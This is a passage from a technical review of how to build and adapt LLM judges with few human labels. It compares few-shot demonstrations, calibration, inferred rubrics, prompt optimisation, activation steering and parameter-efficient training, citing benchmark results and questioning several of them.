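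A small label budget also makes it harder to retrieve similar examples, because the nearest of 50 may not be very similar. Mishra and colleagues retrieved from much larger pools of about 5,700 labelled manifesto sentences and 20,900 violence reports. Similarity also isn't always the best criterion. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) found that reranking the retrieved candidates generally beat plain nearest-neighbour retrieval on five text-classification datasets, especially with more examples in the prompt.

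Wrong or outdated labels can override written instructions. When Mishra and colleagues switched labels in the retrieved examples but left the definitions correct, Mistral's score on the violence reports fell from 0.77 to 0.46, and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 0.81 to 0.43. A developer who revises a rubric should therefore relabel or remove the old examples.

### Hard cases or typical ones

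The argument for hard examples is that a judge learns little from cases it already gets right. *MarginSel* (2025) argues for examples near the boundary between labels, where the model is least certain. Similarly, MLflow, which makes software for testing AI applications, has a tool called MemAlign that stores cases the judge previously got wrong. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) instead chose typical examples for its judge of short stories. It set aside a fifth of 97 human-rated stories, grouped them by score and took representative ones.

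None of these shows which is better for a judge, but hard examples make balancing more difficult. Since surprising labels shift the prior more, two easy "No" cases and two hard "Yes" cases may still bias the judge towards "Yes". Corrections can also be unbalanced. If a judge makes 40 false accepts and 10 false rejects, four out of five corrections will be labelled "No".

For a judge that gives marks out of ten, another choice is whether to show a good answer or a bad one. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) compares the two on RewardBench 2, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The prompt included one answer to a different question and the mark GPT-5.4 had given it. Accuracy was 71.7% without the example, 72.4% with a good answer and 73.8% with a bad one. A good answer from an unrelated category also gave 72.4%, so the example probably made the marks more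 consistent without showing the judge what standard to apply. Averaging eight marks per answer raised accuracy much more, to 81.5%, at five times the cost. With that averaging, adding the bad example made almost no difference (81.7%).

A model can also learn too crude a rule from its examples, as happened with past scores in TASTE. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that models learn to link labels to the length of the examples. Choosing pairs so that the longer response wins about half the time removes that shortcut.

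### Order

Reordering the same examples can matter almost as much as replacing them. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built ten sets of examples for each task and tested each set in ten orders. The standard deviation of accuracy was 2.0 points between orders and 2.3 points between sets. Larger models generally varied less, but GPT-5 Nano varied more between orders than between sets. The tasks were topic classification, knowledge questions and mathematics, so the figures may differ for judges.

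No simple rule gives the best order. Earlier research found that models favour labels near the end of the prompt, but Tan and colleagues found a shift away from those labels. Li and colleagues searched up to 128 random orders for the one that scored best on a development set. About 250 labelled development items were enough to find a nearly optimal order. However, an order that worked well on one mathematics dataset was no better than average on another.

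That search is a poor use of a small budget. It also took more than the 250 items, because each order's score was an average over ten different sets of examples. With one set and 250 items, the margin of error at 80% accuracy is ±5 points, more than twice the typical difference between orders. Running the judge with the examples in two or three random orders and averaging the results requires only extra computation.

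### With or without written reasons

In PERSONAJUDGE, annotators' spoken reasons made examples more useful, but collecting the reasons took extra time. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (Hassell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had the model write the reasons instead. The model answered each training question, saw the correct label, and wrote a critique explaining why that label was right and what lesson might apply elsewhere. For each new question, the software retrieved the five most similar examples, with or without their critiques.

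Across six models and seven tasks, retrieved examples with labels alone raised accuracy by 3.5 points over the zero-shot prompt, and adding the critiques raised it by 7.6. Four of the tasks were close to judging personal taste. The model was given five of a user's 25 labelled choices and had to pick which of two items, such as books or films, was in that user's history. Labels alone raised GPT-5's accuracy on books from 52% to 71%, and critiques didn't raise it further. Over all seven tasks, the best critique method, which also added a summary of the critiques to the prompt, gave GPT-5 only 1.2 points more than labels alone. Hassell and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 already infers the reasons for the labels without critiques.

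Generated reasons are therefore easy to add for a weaker judge, but someone should check them. In a separate test, Hassell and colleagues gave GPT-5 a critique written to defend the wrong label for the question it had to answer. GPT-5's accuracy on a sorting task fell to 26%, from 82% with no critique.

### Remedies and their cost

Balancing labels requires no extra labelling for preference pairs, because swapping the two responses in a demonstration also swaps its label. For accept-or-reject judgments, it can. If people accept 90% of answers, a developer has to label 20 random answers on average to find two rejections. Balanced examples also don't show the judge that most answers are good, so it may reject too many.

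Ahmad and colleagues recommend testing at least four draws of examples and reporting the mean and standard deviation. Five separate draws of four examples use 20 labels and five times the computation of a single draw. Drawing repeatedly from a smaller pool saves labels, but the overlap between draws makes the results look more stable than they are.

Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, corrects the label prior directly. The developer keeps the instructions and examples but replaces the case to be judged with "N/A". As *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) sets out, the judge's probabilities for this empty case then serve as a correction:

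corrected P(label) ∝ P(label given the real case) / P(label given "N/A")

Suppose the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 75% for the input "N/A" and 60% for the borderline answer from the start of the section. Dividing each label's probability for the answer by its probability for "N/A" gives 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8 for "Yes" and 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6 for "No". The corrected probability of "Yes" is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 1.6), or 33%, the same as under balanced labels.

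The correction needs no human labels, but it does need the judge's label probabilities, which a judge that returns only text doesn't provide. With fixed examples, it takes one extra call for the whole set of cases. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a version that takes three because it averages over three kinds of empty input. With retrieved examples, it takes one or three extra calls for every case. Over eight classification datasets, Tan and colleagues found that the correction lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and raised it by 0.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. "N/A" may also be a poor neutral case for a judge, because it is a bad answer to most questions and the judge would be correct to say "No".

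Batch calibration avoids this problem by dividing the judge's probabilities by their average over a batch of real, unlabelled cases. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) lists this formula alongside the original. In Tan and colleagues' tests, batch calibration added 2.4 and 1.4 points. But if most answers in the batch are good, it treats the judge's correct tendency to accept them as bias. Ahmad and colleagues didn't test either correction on their skewed prompt.

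A zero-shot run with the same judge, settings and answers takes one more pass and no extra labels. If the acceptance rate jumps when examples are added to the prompt, as it did with three "Yes" labels, the prompt must have caused it, because the answers haven't changed. Human labels are still needed to find out which rate is closer to the rate human judges would give.

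## Turning a few dozen labels into written criteria

The mix of labels, the length and the order of labelled examples in a prompt can all shift the judge's verdicts. A developer can avoid most of these effects by asking a language model to write criteria that explain the labelled pairs, then putting only the criteria in the judge's prompt. The criteria are shorter than the examples, and a person can read and correct them.

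Jayarao and colleagues' rubrics did about as well as seven examples, but whoever wrote them knew the right answers. Inferring a rubric from labels avoids the need for such a writer. Inferred rubrics, like examples, are most fairly compared with good instructions written without labels.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles, its constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from the judgments and recovers the principles.

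In this method, a language model looks at one labelled pair at a time and proposes principles that would explain the label, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies every remaining principle to every training pair and records whether the principle favours one response, and which one, or isn't relevant. The method discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or don't help to reproduce the labels. It ranks the rest by the number of correct verdicts minus the number of incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

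Findeis and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs of chatbot answers, each labelled by four people. They used 65 pairs to write the constitution and another 65 to test it, and repeated this with six random seeds. With the constitution, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often as it did with standard instructions. They then flipped every label, so that the worse answer counted as better. GPT-4o agreed with the flipped labels 27% of the time with standard instructions and 66% of the time with the constitution.

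So the 65 labels added 39 points when the standard was the opposite of what the judge had learned, but nothing when it had already learned the standard. Most real tasks fall between these two cases. Using more labels didn't obviously help. With 324 training pairs, agreement with the flipped labels was 61%, against 34% for standard instructions. The judge also has to be capable of following criteria that contradict what it has learned. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance on the flipped labels when given the same constitutions.

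### How 70 pairs become five criteria

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Alibaba and Ant Group that stops using new labels once they no longer lead to new criteria.

The method starts with a single pair. Qwen3-32B receives the prompt, both responses and the label, and writes criteria that favour the preferred response. It then judges the pair using those criteria. If it picks the wrong response, it gets feedback on the error and revises the criteria, up to ten times. On human-labelled pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset, its choice matched the label 86% of the time with the initial criteria and 96% after revision.

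Reproducing one label is a weak test of the criteria, because the model had that label when it wrote them. The rule "prefer the answer with more headings" would pass whenever the preferred answer happened to have more headings.

Criteria from different pairs also overlap. To remove the repetition, Xie and colleagues convert each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then measure the variety of a set of criteria R by its coding rate:

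coding rate = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|))

Each column of E is the embedding of one criterion, |R| is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix and ε is a tolerance, set to 0.5. EᵀE contains the similarity between each pair of criteria. The determinant (det) is larger when the criteria differ more.

For embeddings of length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of ½ log 5, or 0.80. Adding an unrelated criterion raises the rate to 1.10, adding a near-paraphrase with a similarity of 0.8 raises it to 0.93, and adding an exact copy leaves it unchanged. If the set already contains two unrelated criteria, copying one of them lowers the rate from 1.10 to 1.07, because the formula divides by the number of criteria.

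The method works through the pairs in batches of ten. After each batch, it rebuilds the core set by repeatedly adding whichever criterion raises the coding rate most. It stops when two batches in a row add almost nothing, which happened after 70 pairs. That left about 60 criteria, which a language model organised under five headings: factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements, clarity, completeness, and faithfulness to tone and context. Each heading has a few concrete checks, such as flagging uncertainty instead of guessing.

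This stopping rule shows that the criteria from new pairs resemble earlier ones, but it doesn't measure agreement with people. More labels might still improve the judge by showing which criteria matter most. Inverse Constitutional AI uses labels this way, scoring each principle on all the training pairs. Xie and colleagues describe that method as often lacking verification, which seems to conflict with this scoring step.

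### The rubric against other prompts

Xie and colleagues compared the rubric with other prompts on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. These are the average accuracies:

| Prompt | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 81.8% | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Five demonstrations | 79.3% | 81.5% | 85.2% |
| Expert-written instructions (Arena-Hard) | 82.3% | 82.9% | 87.8% |
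| Inverse Constitutional AI | 84.5% | 83.5% | 87.8% |
| Rubric from human-labelled pairs | 84.6% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| Rubric from GPT-4-labelled pairs | 84.4% | 85.1% | 88.0% |

Demonstrations lowered the average for all three judges, and the rubric raised it by 2.5 to 3.8 points. The rubric drew on 70 labelled pairs and the demonstrations on five, so the comparison doesn't hold the number of labels equal. The rubric beat the expert-written instructions, which used no labelled pairs, by 1.1 to 3.3 points.

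Extra votes don't explain the gain, because each benchmark used the same number of verdicts for every prompt. The judge's decision was the majority of ten verdicts on RewardBench 2, the majority of five on RewardBench and JudgeBench, and a single verdict on RM-Bench. On RewardBench 2, the rubric's advantage stayed at six to seven points whether the judge gave one verdict or 30.

The advantage over Inverse Constitutional AI is less certain. With Qwen3-8B, the two methods were 0.15 points apart. With Qwen3-32B, the new rubric led by 2.7 points, but nearly all of that gap came from JudgeBench, where it scored 80.9% and Inverse Constitutional AI scored 70.9%. JudgeBench is the smallest of the four benchmarks, with 350 pairs. With Qwen3-14B, Inverse Constitutional AI was ahead by a point.

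GPT-4's labels produced almost as good a rubric as human labels did. This makes sense because the five headings contain little that a capable model wouldn't already associate with a good answer. On these benchmarks, the labels seem to have mainly prompted the judge to apply common standards it had already learned. Labels might help much more with unusual standards, as the flipped labels did, but these benchmarks contain few unusual standards.

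The reminder had large effects where the judge tended to overlook a standard. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 37% to 51% on the RM-Bench chat pairs where the wrong answer is more polished in style. On RewardBench 2, it gained ten points on safety and nine on factual accuracy, but less than one on mathematics.

The rubric also depended less on the choice of labelled pairs than demonstrations often do. Xie and colleagues repeated the process five times with different pairs, and the standard deviation was below 0.4 points on every benchmark. However, a rubric that suits one judge can be wrong for another. This one lowered Qwen3-14B's score on RM-Bench from 87.7% to 83.2%, while the rubric from GPT-4's labels raised it from the same starting point to 88.7%.

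### Which steps matter

Xie and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method, with Qwen3-32B as the judge:

| Version | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 75.6% | 85.7% |
| Criteria written once, never revised | 79.8% | 86.1% |
| Criteria revised without checking the label | 82.0% | 85.8% |
| Criteria chosen at random, not for variety | 79.1% | 86.8% |
| Flat list instead of five headings | 81.1% | 87.4% |
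| Full method | 82.3% | 88.1% |

Writing criteria once, without the refinements, produced 4.3 of the 6.7 points gained on RewardBench 2, and even a random selection of criteria produced 3.6. Checking the revised criteria against the label added 0.3 points there, which is within the variation between runs, but it added 2.3 points on RM-Bench.

A developer with little time could therefore get much of the benefit by having a strong model propose criteria from a few dozen pairs and then editing the list by hand. But reliably detecting a gain of 2.8 points, the size of Qwen3-8B's, takes about 1,500 test labels if the two prompts being compared differ in correctness on 15% of pairs. That is over 20 times as many labels as it took to build the rubric.

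### Do 70 pairs beat 26 million?

Xie and colleagues report that the ordinary Qwen3-8B judge, using a rubric derived from 70 preference pairs, scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.2%. By their description, the rubric approach needed about 370,000 times less data.

But the untrained judge, Qwen3-8B, nearly matched the trained reward model without the rubric. With no examples, it averaged 81.8% over the four benchmarks, compared with 82.0% for the reward model, and it was 4.3 points ahead on RM-Bench. The 70 pairs raised its average to 84.6%. The rest of the score comes from Qwen3-8B's earlier training, which included human preference data not counted in the 70 pairs.

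The judge also used much more computation per case. A standard reward model produces a score in one pass, whereas the judge wrote out its reasoning and, on RewardBench 2, did so ten times. The judge's lead on that benchmark may also partly reflect how the scores were averaged. Xie and colleagues' overall scores seem to give larger subsets more weight. For Qwen3-32B with the rubric, a simple average of the six subset scores is 79.4%, not 82.3%. If the reward model's published score is a simple average, the 2.7-point lead could shrink or disappear.

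Another reward model in the same table shows most clearly how much training can add. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M averaged 90.9%, higher than any prompted judge, including Claude 4 Sonnet with the rubric. The rubric raised Llama 3.1 8B's average as a prompted judge by 2.4 points, from 59.4% to 61.8%, while the reward model built on Llama scored about 30 points higher. A rubric can only direct abilities the judge already has, a limit Xie and colleagues acknowledge.

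### Rubrics that mislead the judge

Some systems have the judge write a new rubric for every case, with no labels to check it. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) tested this in *C2* with two judges they had trained on 5,000 preference pairs, a weaker one built on Tulu 3 8B and a stronger one built on Qwen3-8B. Self-written rubrics lowered the weaker judge's average accuracy from 55.0% to 52.8% and raised the stronger judge's from 74.7% to 75.6%.

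The small averages conceal large effects in both directions. Kawabata and Sugawara had GPT-5 rate several rubrics for each case and picked 300 cases that had at least one good rubric and one bad one:

| Rubric | Tulu 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

These figures probably overstate how much a good rubric helps. GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on whether they separated the preferred response from the rejected one, so a good rating partly means the rubric pointed to the right answer. But bad rubrics are a real danger, since the judges followed them on cases they would otherwise have got right.

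Kawabata and Sugawara teach the judge when to ignore a rubric. For each labelled pair, the base model writes 16 rubrics, and software measures how each rubric changes the log-probability of the correct verdict relative to the wrong one. The most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair become training data. One model learns to write helpful rubrics, and another learns to recognise misleading ones and judge without them.

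This raised the averages to 58.3% for Tulu and 78.5% for Qwen. It also made the judges more robust to bad rubrics. When the share of bad rubrics rose from one in ten to nine in ten, the ordinary Qwen judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while the new one's fell only from 76% to 70%. The method still used 5,000 labelled pairs, far more than a small budget allows. A simpler safeguard for a developer with one fixed rubric is to run the judge with and without that rubric on the same test labels.

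Rubrics written from the prompt alone can also do poorly. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) tested them on JudgeBench and on human votes from Chatbot Arena, and found accuracies of 41.5% to 56.7%. A model that hasn't seen any responses can list what a good answer needs, but it can't anticipate the mistakes that will separate two real responses.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) warns that criteria inferred from preferred and rejected responses can reflect incidental differences within the labelled pairs, such as length. It instead starts from general principles and derives criteria from the differences between two responses, without using the pair's preference label.

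A model given only an overall preference has to guess what is wrong and where. Comments can provide this information, which could reduce the guesswork. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) infers criteria from comments that experts attach to particular passages, and refines the rubric by checking whether it matches those comments. In PERSONAJUDGE, too, the judge learned more from people's reasons than from their verdicts alone.

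### Rubric writers trained on thousands of pairs

With a larger budget, a developer can train a model to write a rubric for each new prompt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, generated training data by showing a language model better and worse responses to the same prompt. The model wrote hard rules for explicit requirements, such as a word limit, and principles for broader qualities, such as sound reasoning. The researchers kept a rubric only if the model reproduced the preference label when using it.

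They then trained one 8-billion-parameter model to write rubrics from the prompt alone and another to judge with them. Together, the two models averaged 70.1% over ten test sets, or 73.0% with five votes. The untrained Qwen3-8B averaged 57.7% when it wrote and applied its own rubrics. Two larger commercial models got a similar benefit without training. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 64.9% when judging directly and 71.3% with rubrics from GPT-4.1 Mini.

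In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used fewer pairs, drawn from the OpenRubrics dataset of about 35,600. A large model first analyses each response separately, quoting the passages that support each point, and then writes a short rubric from the differences between the responses. They trained a rubric writer on 3,000 such cases and gave its rubrics to an untrained Qwen3-8B judge. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 85.8%, compared with 76.4% for direct judging and 79.0% when the training rubrics were written in one step, without the analysis. Accuracy was 85.6% with 1,000 training cases and 86.0% with 12,000, so most of the benefit came from the first 1,000.

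That nine-point gain depends heavily on the baseline. In CDRRM's tests, Qwen3-8B scored 79.7% on RewardBench and 74.7% on RM-Bench when judging directly. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the same model scored 92.9% and 86.9% without a rubric, probably because it wrote out long reasoning first and, on RewardBench, voted five times. The trained rubric writer raised CDRRM's judge to 90.4% and 86.1%, slightly below what the model scored in Xie and colleagues' tests without any task labels. It therefore makes sense to turn on written reasoning before using thousands of labels to train a rubric writer.

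CDRRM's rubric writer is also given both responses, so it is partly a judge itself. In one example, the rejected summary breaks off mid-sentence, and the rubric's first rule forbids this. The rubric writer has already found the decisive fault before the judge applies the rubric. From the training labels, the rubric writer may have learned to spot such faults as much as to state general criteria.

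### Criteria for images and criteria as code

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies Xie and colleagues' approach to judges of generated images, using as few as 100 preference pairs. The rubrics raised agreement with people by 1.7 to 6.3 points across three judges and four test sets.

Judges gained far more when the model writing the rubric also saw human-chosen examples with reasons, taken from the benchmark's own training data. On HPDv3, a large set of human choices between images, Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with the human choice 67.2% of the time without a rubric, 70.2% with an ordinary rubric and 85.0% with the example-guided one. Much of the improvement came from reduced position bias. The judge's accuracy had differed by 34.6 points depending on which image came first, and the guided rubric cut this gap to 10.3 points.

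The gain is surprisingly large, since HPSv3, a reward model for images, scored 76.9% on the same test. If the result holds up, it suggests that a few well-explained examples from the target task can help more than many pairs from elsewhere.

Criteria can also be written as programs. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short Python programs, each scoring a response on one quality such as relevance or clarity. Every request to the model included ten labelled examples from a validation set of up to 500 per dataset. They used the same validation set to discard weak programs, set each program's threshold for abstaining, and weight the votes of the rest.

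Fewer than 20 programs usually remained, and their combined verdicts averaged 78.1% accuracy across five datasets, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5. The programs judged about 440 pairs a second on a desktop processor, so this approach suits someone who has a very large number of cases and for whom moderate accuracy is enough, but it makes poor use of scarce labels. Many of the labels in these tests came from GPT-4, and Huang and colleagues left out pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed.

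### Letting software rewrite the instructions

Rubric induction is a special case of prompt optimisation, in which software tries many versions of the instructions and keeps the ones that score best on labelled cases. *GEPA* (2025) introduced one of the best-known methods. A language model reads records of how the current prompt performed, works out what went wrong and proposes new wording. To preserve variety, the method keeps prompts that do best on different subsets of the cases, even if their average scores are lower.

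GEPA reached its best results after 79 to 737 runs on training examples, while the reinforcement-learning method it was compared with used 24,000. Each run uses one example, and examples can recur, so the number of different training labels can't exceed the number of runs. But choosing between prompts takes further labelled cases, and the total budgets ranged from 1,839 to 7,051 runs. The tests covered tasks such as following instructions, not judging.

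Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested GEPA and four other optimisers on a judge. The judge rated turns in German and English shopping conversations, and the target was the average of human ratings for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Labels arrived gradually, and the software checked whether to change the prompt after 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417 of them. Two optimisers chose examples for the prompt, and one rewrote only the rubric. GEPA and SIMBA made broader changes, and SIMBA added both rules and examples.

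Kleinkop and colleagues found no single optimiser or update schedule that was best for both judge models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 4. But repeated optimisation restored accuracy after they deliberately changed the mix of cases. Their experiment assumed that a human rating was available for every turn, which real users rarely provide.

Choosing a prompt is unreliable with so few labels. The rubric optimiser generates twelve candidate rubrics and compares them with the current one on cases from the previous round, so at the second update it chooses among thirteen prompts using at most 20 labelled turns. With 20 labels and only eight prompts, Arawjo often ended up with a suboptimal one. A developer with a few dozen labels would do better to compare two or three clearly different rubrics than to let software search through dozens.

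## Adapting a model with tens to a few thousand labels

Demonstrations and rubrics change only the text given to a judge. With an open model, a developer can also edit the numbers the judge computes while reaching a verdict, or train some of its weights. This takes from a dozen to several thousand labels, usually far fewer than a full reward model needs. It also requires access that companies rarely give to their best models, so a developer should check whether a stronger closed model does better without any changes.

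### Inserting averages into the attention heads

A language model contains hundreds of attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier text to the current position. Researchers have found that a few of these heads often hold most of what the model has picked up about a task from examples. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses this to build a judge in four steps:

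1. Put each labelled example into a fixed template that ends by asking for a verdict. Run the model on it and record the output of every head at the last token.
2. Average each head's outputs over the examples.
3. Choose which heads to use. A search tries random selections of heads and, over 600 steps, favours those that lead to correct verdicts on labelled examples.
4. For a new response, ask whether it meets the criteria, insert the stored averages at the chosen heads, and use the probability of "Yes" as the score.

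The weights never change, and the prompt for a new case contains no examples, so it stays short. The researchers tried this on two 7-billion-parameter models that accept both images and text. These are the results on RewardBench:

| Method | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 57.9% | 72.0% |
| Eight demonstrations in the prompt | 50.7% | 74.6% |
| Inserted averages | 68.8% | 77.2% |

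The method used up to 130 examples from each of RewardBench's four categories, or 520 labels in all, but most of the gain came with far fewer. Qwen scored 76.1% with 12 examples and between 76.0% and 76.9% with 20, 40 and 80, without a steady rise. The search for heads also needs labels, so the 12-example version may have used more than 12 labels.

The researchers also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual low-compute way to train a model. It trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. With 130 examples, LoRA brought Qwen only to 73.6%.

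GPT-4o scored 87.6% on the same test with no examples. Jayarao and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter judge averaged about 90% on RewardBench just by writing out its reasoning, though on a slightly different set of pairs. Someone who can choose the model would gain more from using a newer one than from steering an old one.

The paper argues that the method suits narrow, well-defined tasks such as safety, because a few examples can define them, but its results on text don't support this. Safety scores rose by only two points for each model, while reasoning scores rose by 16 points for LLaVA and 8 for Qwen. On a test with images, LLaVA's safety score rose from 5% to 82%, but random guessing would score about 50%, so the original model was ranking nearly every pair the wrong way round.

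### PreferenceHack and the value of one fact

The same paper introduced PreferenceHack, which tests whether a judge can overcome a known bias after a few examples. Each bias has 80 labelled pairs for learning and 920 for testing. GPT-4o-mini wrote the worse response in each pair to appeal to the bias. For the length bias, it wrote repetitive summaries of Reddit posts to pair with short human-written ones. For the positivity bias, it rewrote good answers as cheerful flattery with no useful content.

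| Judge | Length | Format | Positivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 3.9% | 48.0% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no examples | 1.4% | 41.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, eight demonstrations | 8.7% | 47.4% | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, inserted averages | 78.4% | 68.3% | 96.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, no examples | 14.5% | 44.9% | 59.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, inserted averages | 49.2% | 79.9% | 90.1% |

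The rise from 1.4% to 78.4% is less impressive than it looks because the judge could already distinguish the two summaries. It chose the longer one almost every time, so reversing all its verdicts would have given 98.6%. The examples only had to convey that the longer summary should lose.

The padded response in the length test is always worse, so the rule "pick the shorter summary" would probably beat the adapted judge. The test therefore can't show whether the judge learned anything subtler than that. A fair test would also include pairs in which the longer response is better, since Cao and colleagues found that people's preference for length differs between datasets.

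Part of the gain also came from changing the question. Scoring each response alone by the probability of "Yes", with no examples, raised LLaVA's score on length from 14.5% to 45.5%, almost as high as the full method. Qwen scored only 17.7% with the same change, so most of its gain came from the examples.

### Soft prompts: instructions without words

A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. Soft prompt tuning adds extra vectors that correspond to no word and trains them while the model's own weights stay fixed. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) put 32 such vectors in front of the rubric and the reply to be judged, which came from a shopping chatbot. They trained the vectors to make the model output the average human rating, rounded to a whole number. They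 trained a separate set for each combination of model and quality (bias, toxicity or personalisation).

The trained part is tiny, but it was trained on 9,615 replies, each rated by three people, which makes almost 29,000 ratings for each quality. Another 1,941 replies served as the test set. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well the method would work with a few hundred labels.

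It says more about what was wrong with the judges beforehand. Janusko and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement. Llama 3.1 8B had these results on toxicity:

| Version | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Short rubric | −0.54 |
| Short rubric, with the ratings reversed afterwards | 0.39 |
| Full guideline written for the human annotators | 0.64 |
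| Short rubric with trained vectors | 0.75 |

On this scale, 1 meant very toxic and 5 meant harmless, and the model was partly using it backwards. Replacing the short rubric with the annotators' guideline required no labels and produced about nine-tenths of the improvement. The guideline helped less reliably on bias and personalisation. The trained vectors beat the short rubric for all four models on all three qualities, and they beat the guideline too.

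With trained vectors, Qwen 3.5 9B also agreed with people more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did. But Janusko and colleagues gave the two GPT models only the short rubric, and the full guideline might have closed the gap. The toxicity vectors partly carried over to 940 texts from another dataset, ToxiGen, where alpha was 0.62 for Qwen 3.5 9B and 0.41 for Llama 3.1 8B.

*Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) applies a learned correction deeper inside the model, at a single layer. A small trained component computes the correction from the judge's internal state and original rating probabilities, so it differs from case to case, unlike the stored averages in an activation reward model. The aim is to match the whole spread of human ratings. If two of three annotators give a 4 and the other gives a 2, the judge should assign a probability near 67% to 4 and near 33%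 to 2.

The distance between the judge's spread of ratings and the human spread runs from 0 (identical) to 0.83 (no overlap). Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the model's internals reduced the average distance for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.565 to 0.352. A standard formula that adjusts only the judge's rating probabilities reduced it to 0.377, which is 88% of the correction's improvement. The correction also raised the average rank correlation with people's average scores from 0.449 to 0.579. LoRA training matched the human spread more closely still, but trained about 88 times as many parameters.

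Imitating human ratings can also go wrong on a small dataset. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) used LoRA to train two models on people's answers to questions about dividing resources fairly. Phi-4-14B improved on some questions by giving the most common human answer whether or not the division was fair. Gemma-3-27B's accuracy fell by over 40% on others. Raw agreement can hide a model's defaulting to the most common answer, so sensitivity and specificity are worth checking after any training of this kind.

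### GFRIEND: many judgements from one label

One preference label can yield several training examples if it is used to mark a model's own judgements as right or wrong. *GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) first trains a model in step-by-step reasoning. The model then judges each of 3,000 labelled pairs several times, with varied prompts and without seeing the label. *GFRIEND* matches each right judgement of a pair with each wrong one, so two right and three wrong judgements yield six training examples.

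The model then trains with a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better text in each example more probable relative to the worse one. Zhao and colleagues give more weight to some examples than others. A judgement gets a level g of 2 if it is right and confident, 1 if right and unsure, −1 if wrong and unsure, and −2 if wrong and confident. The weight is:

weight = log(1 + e^(α|g(right) − g(wrong)|))

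With α = 1, two confident judgements get a weight of 4.0 and two low-confidence ones get 2.1. "Confident" here means the model assigned high probability to its own wording, which isn't quite the same as being sure of the verdict.

Training raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 65.0% to 80.4% on RewardBench, and from 51%, about chance, to 83% on pairs of answers to medical questions. But GPT-4o scored 81% on the medical pairs with no training, so a stronger model could already apply the standard that Llama had to learn.

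The comparison with ordinary reward models is weak. Zhao and colleagues trained one on the same 3,000 general pairs, and it scored 46.7% and 44.2% on two of the tests, below chance, so something probably went wrong in its training. It is also puzzling that replacing the method's weighted DPO with standard DPO lowered its score from 83.9% to 66.2%. If α is near 1, the weights vary by less than a factor of two, so an 18-point difference would be surprising.

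It is also unclear how much the human preferences helped on general chat. Wang and colleagues' self-taught judge, a larger Llama 3 model, gained 13 points on RewardBench after training on responses with deliberately added mistakes, without any human labels.

### Synthetic pairs without text

*Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) enlarges a small preference dataset without generating any text. Its method, LENS, starts from the embedding of each response, which here is the 4,096 numbers in the language model's final internal state. A small network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress an embedding to 16 numbers and then restore it. Adding a little random noise to the 16 numbers before restoring them produces a synthetic embedding, which represents a response similar to the original. Each synthetic embedding keeps the original response's label, preferred or rejected.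 A small reward model then trains on the real and synthetic pairs.

This assumes that a slight change to a response doesn't reverse the preference. Tao and colleagues prove that the order stays the same if the original gap in quality is large compared with the noise and the restoring error. Pairs close in quality are therefore the ones at risk of being reversed. In the Schrödinger's cat example, changing one word made a correct answer wrong, and noise in an embedding might blur that kind of difference.

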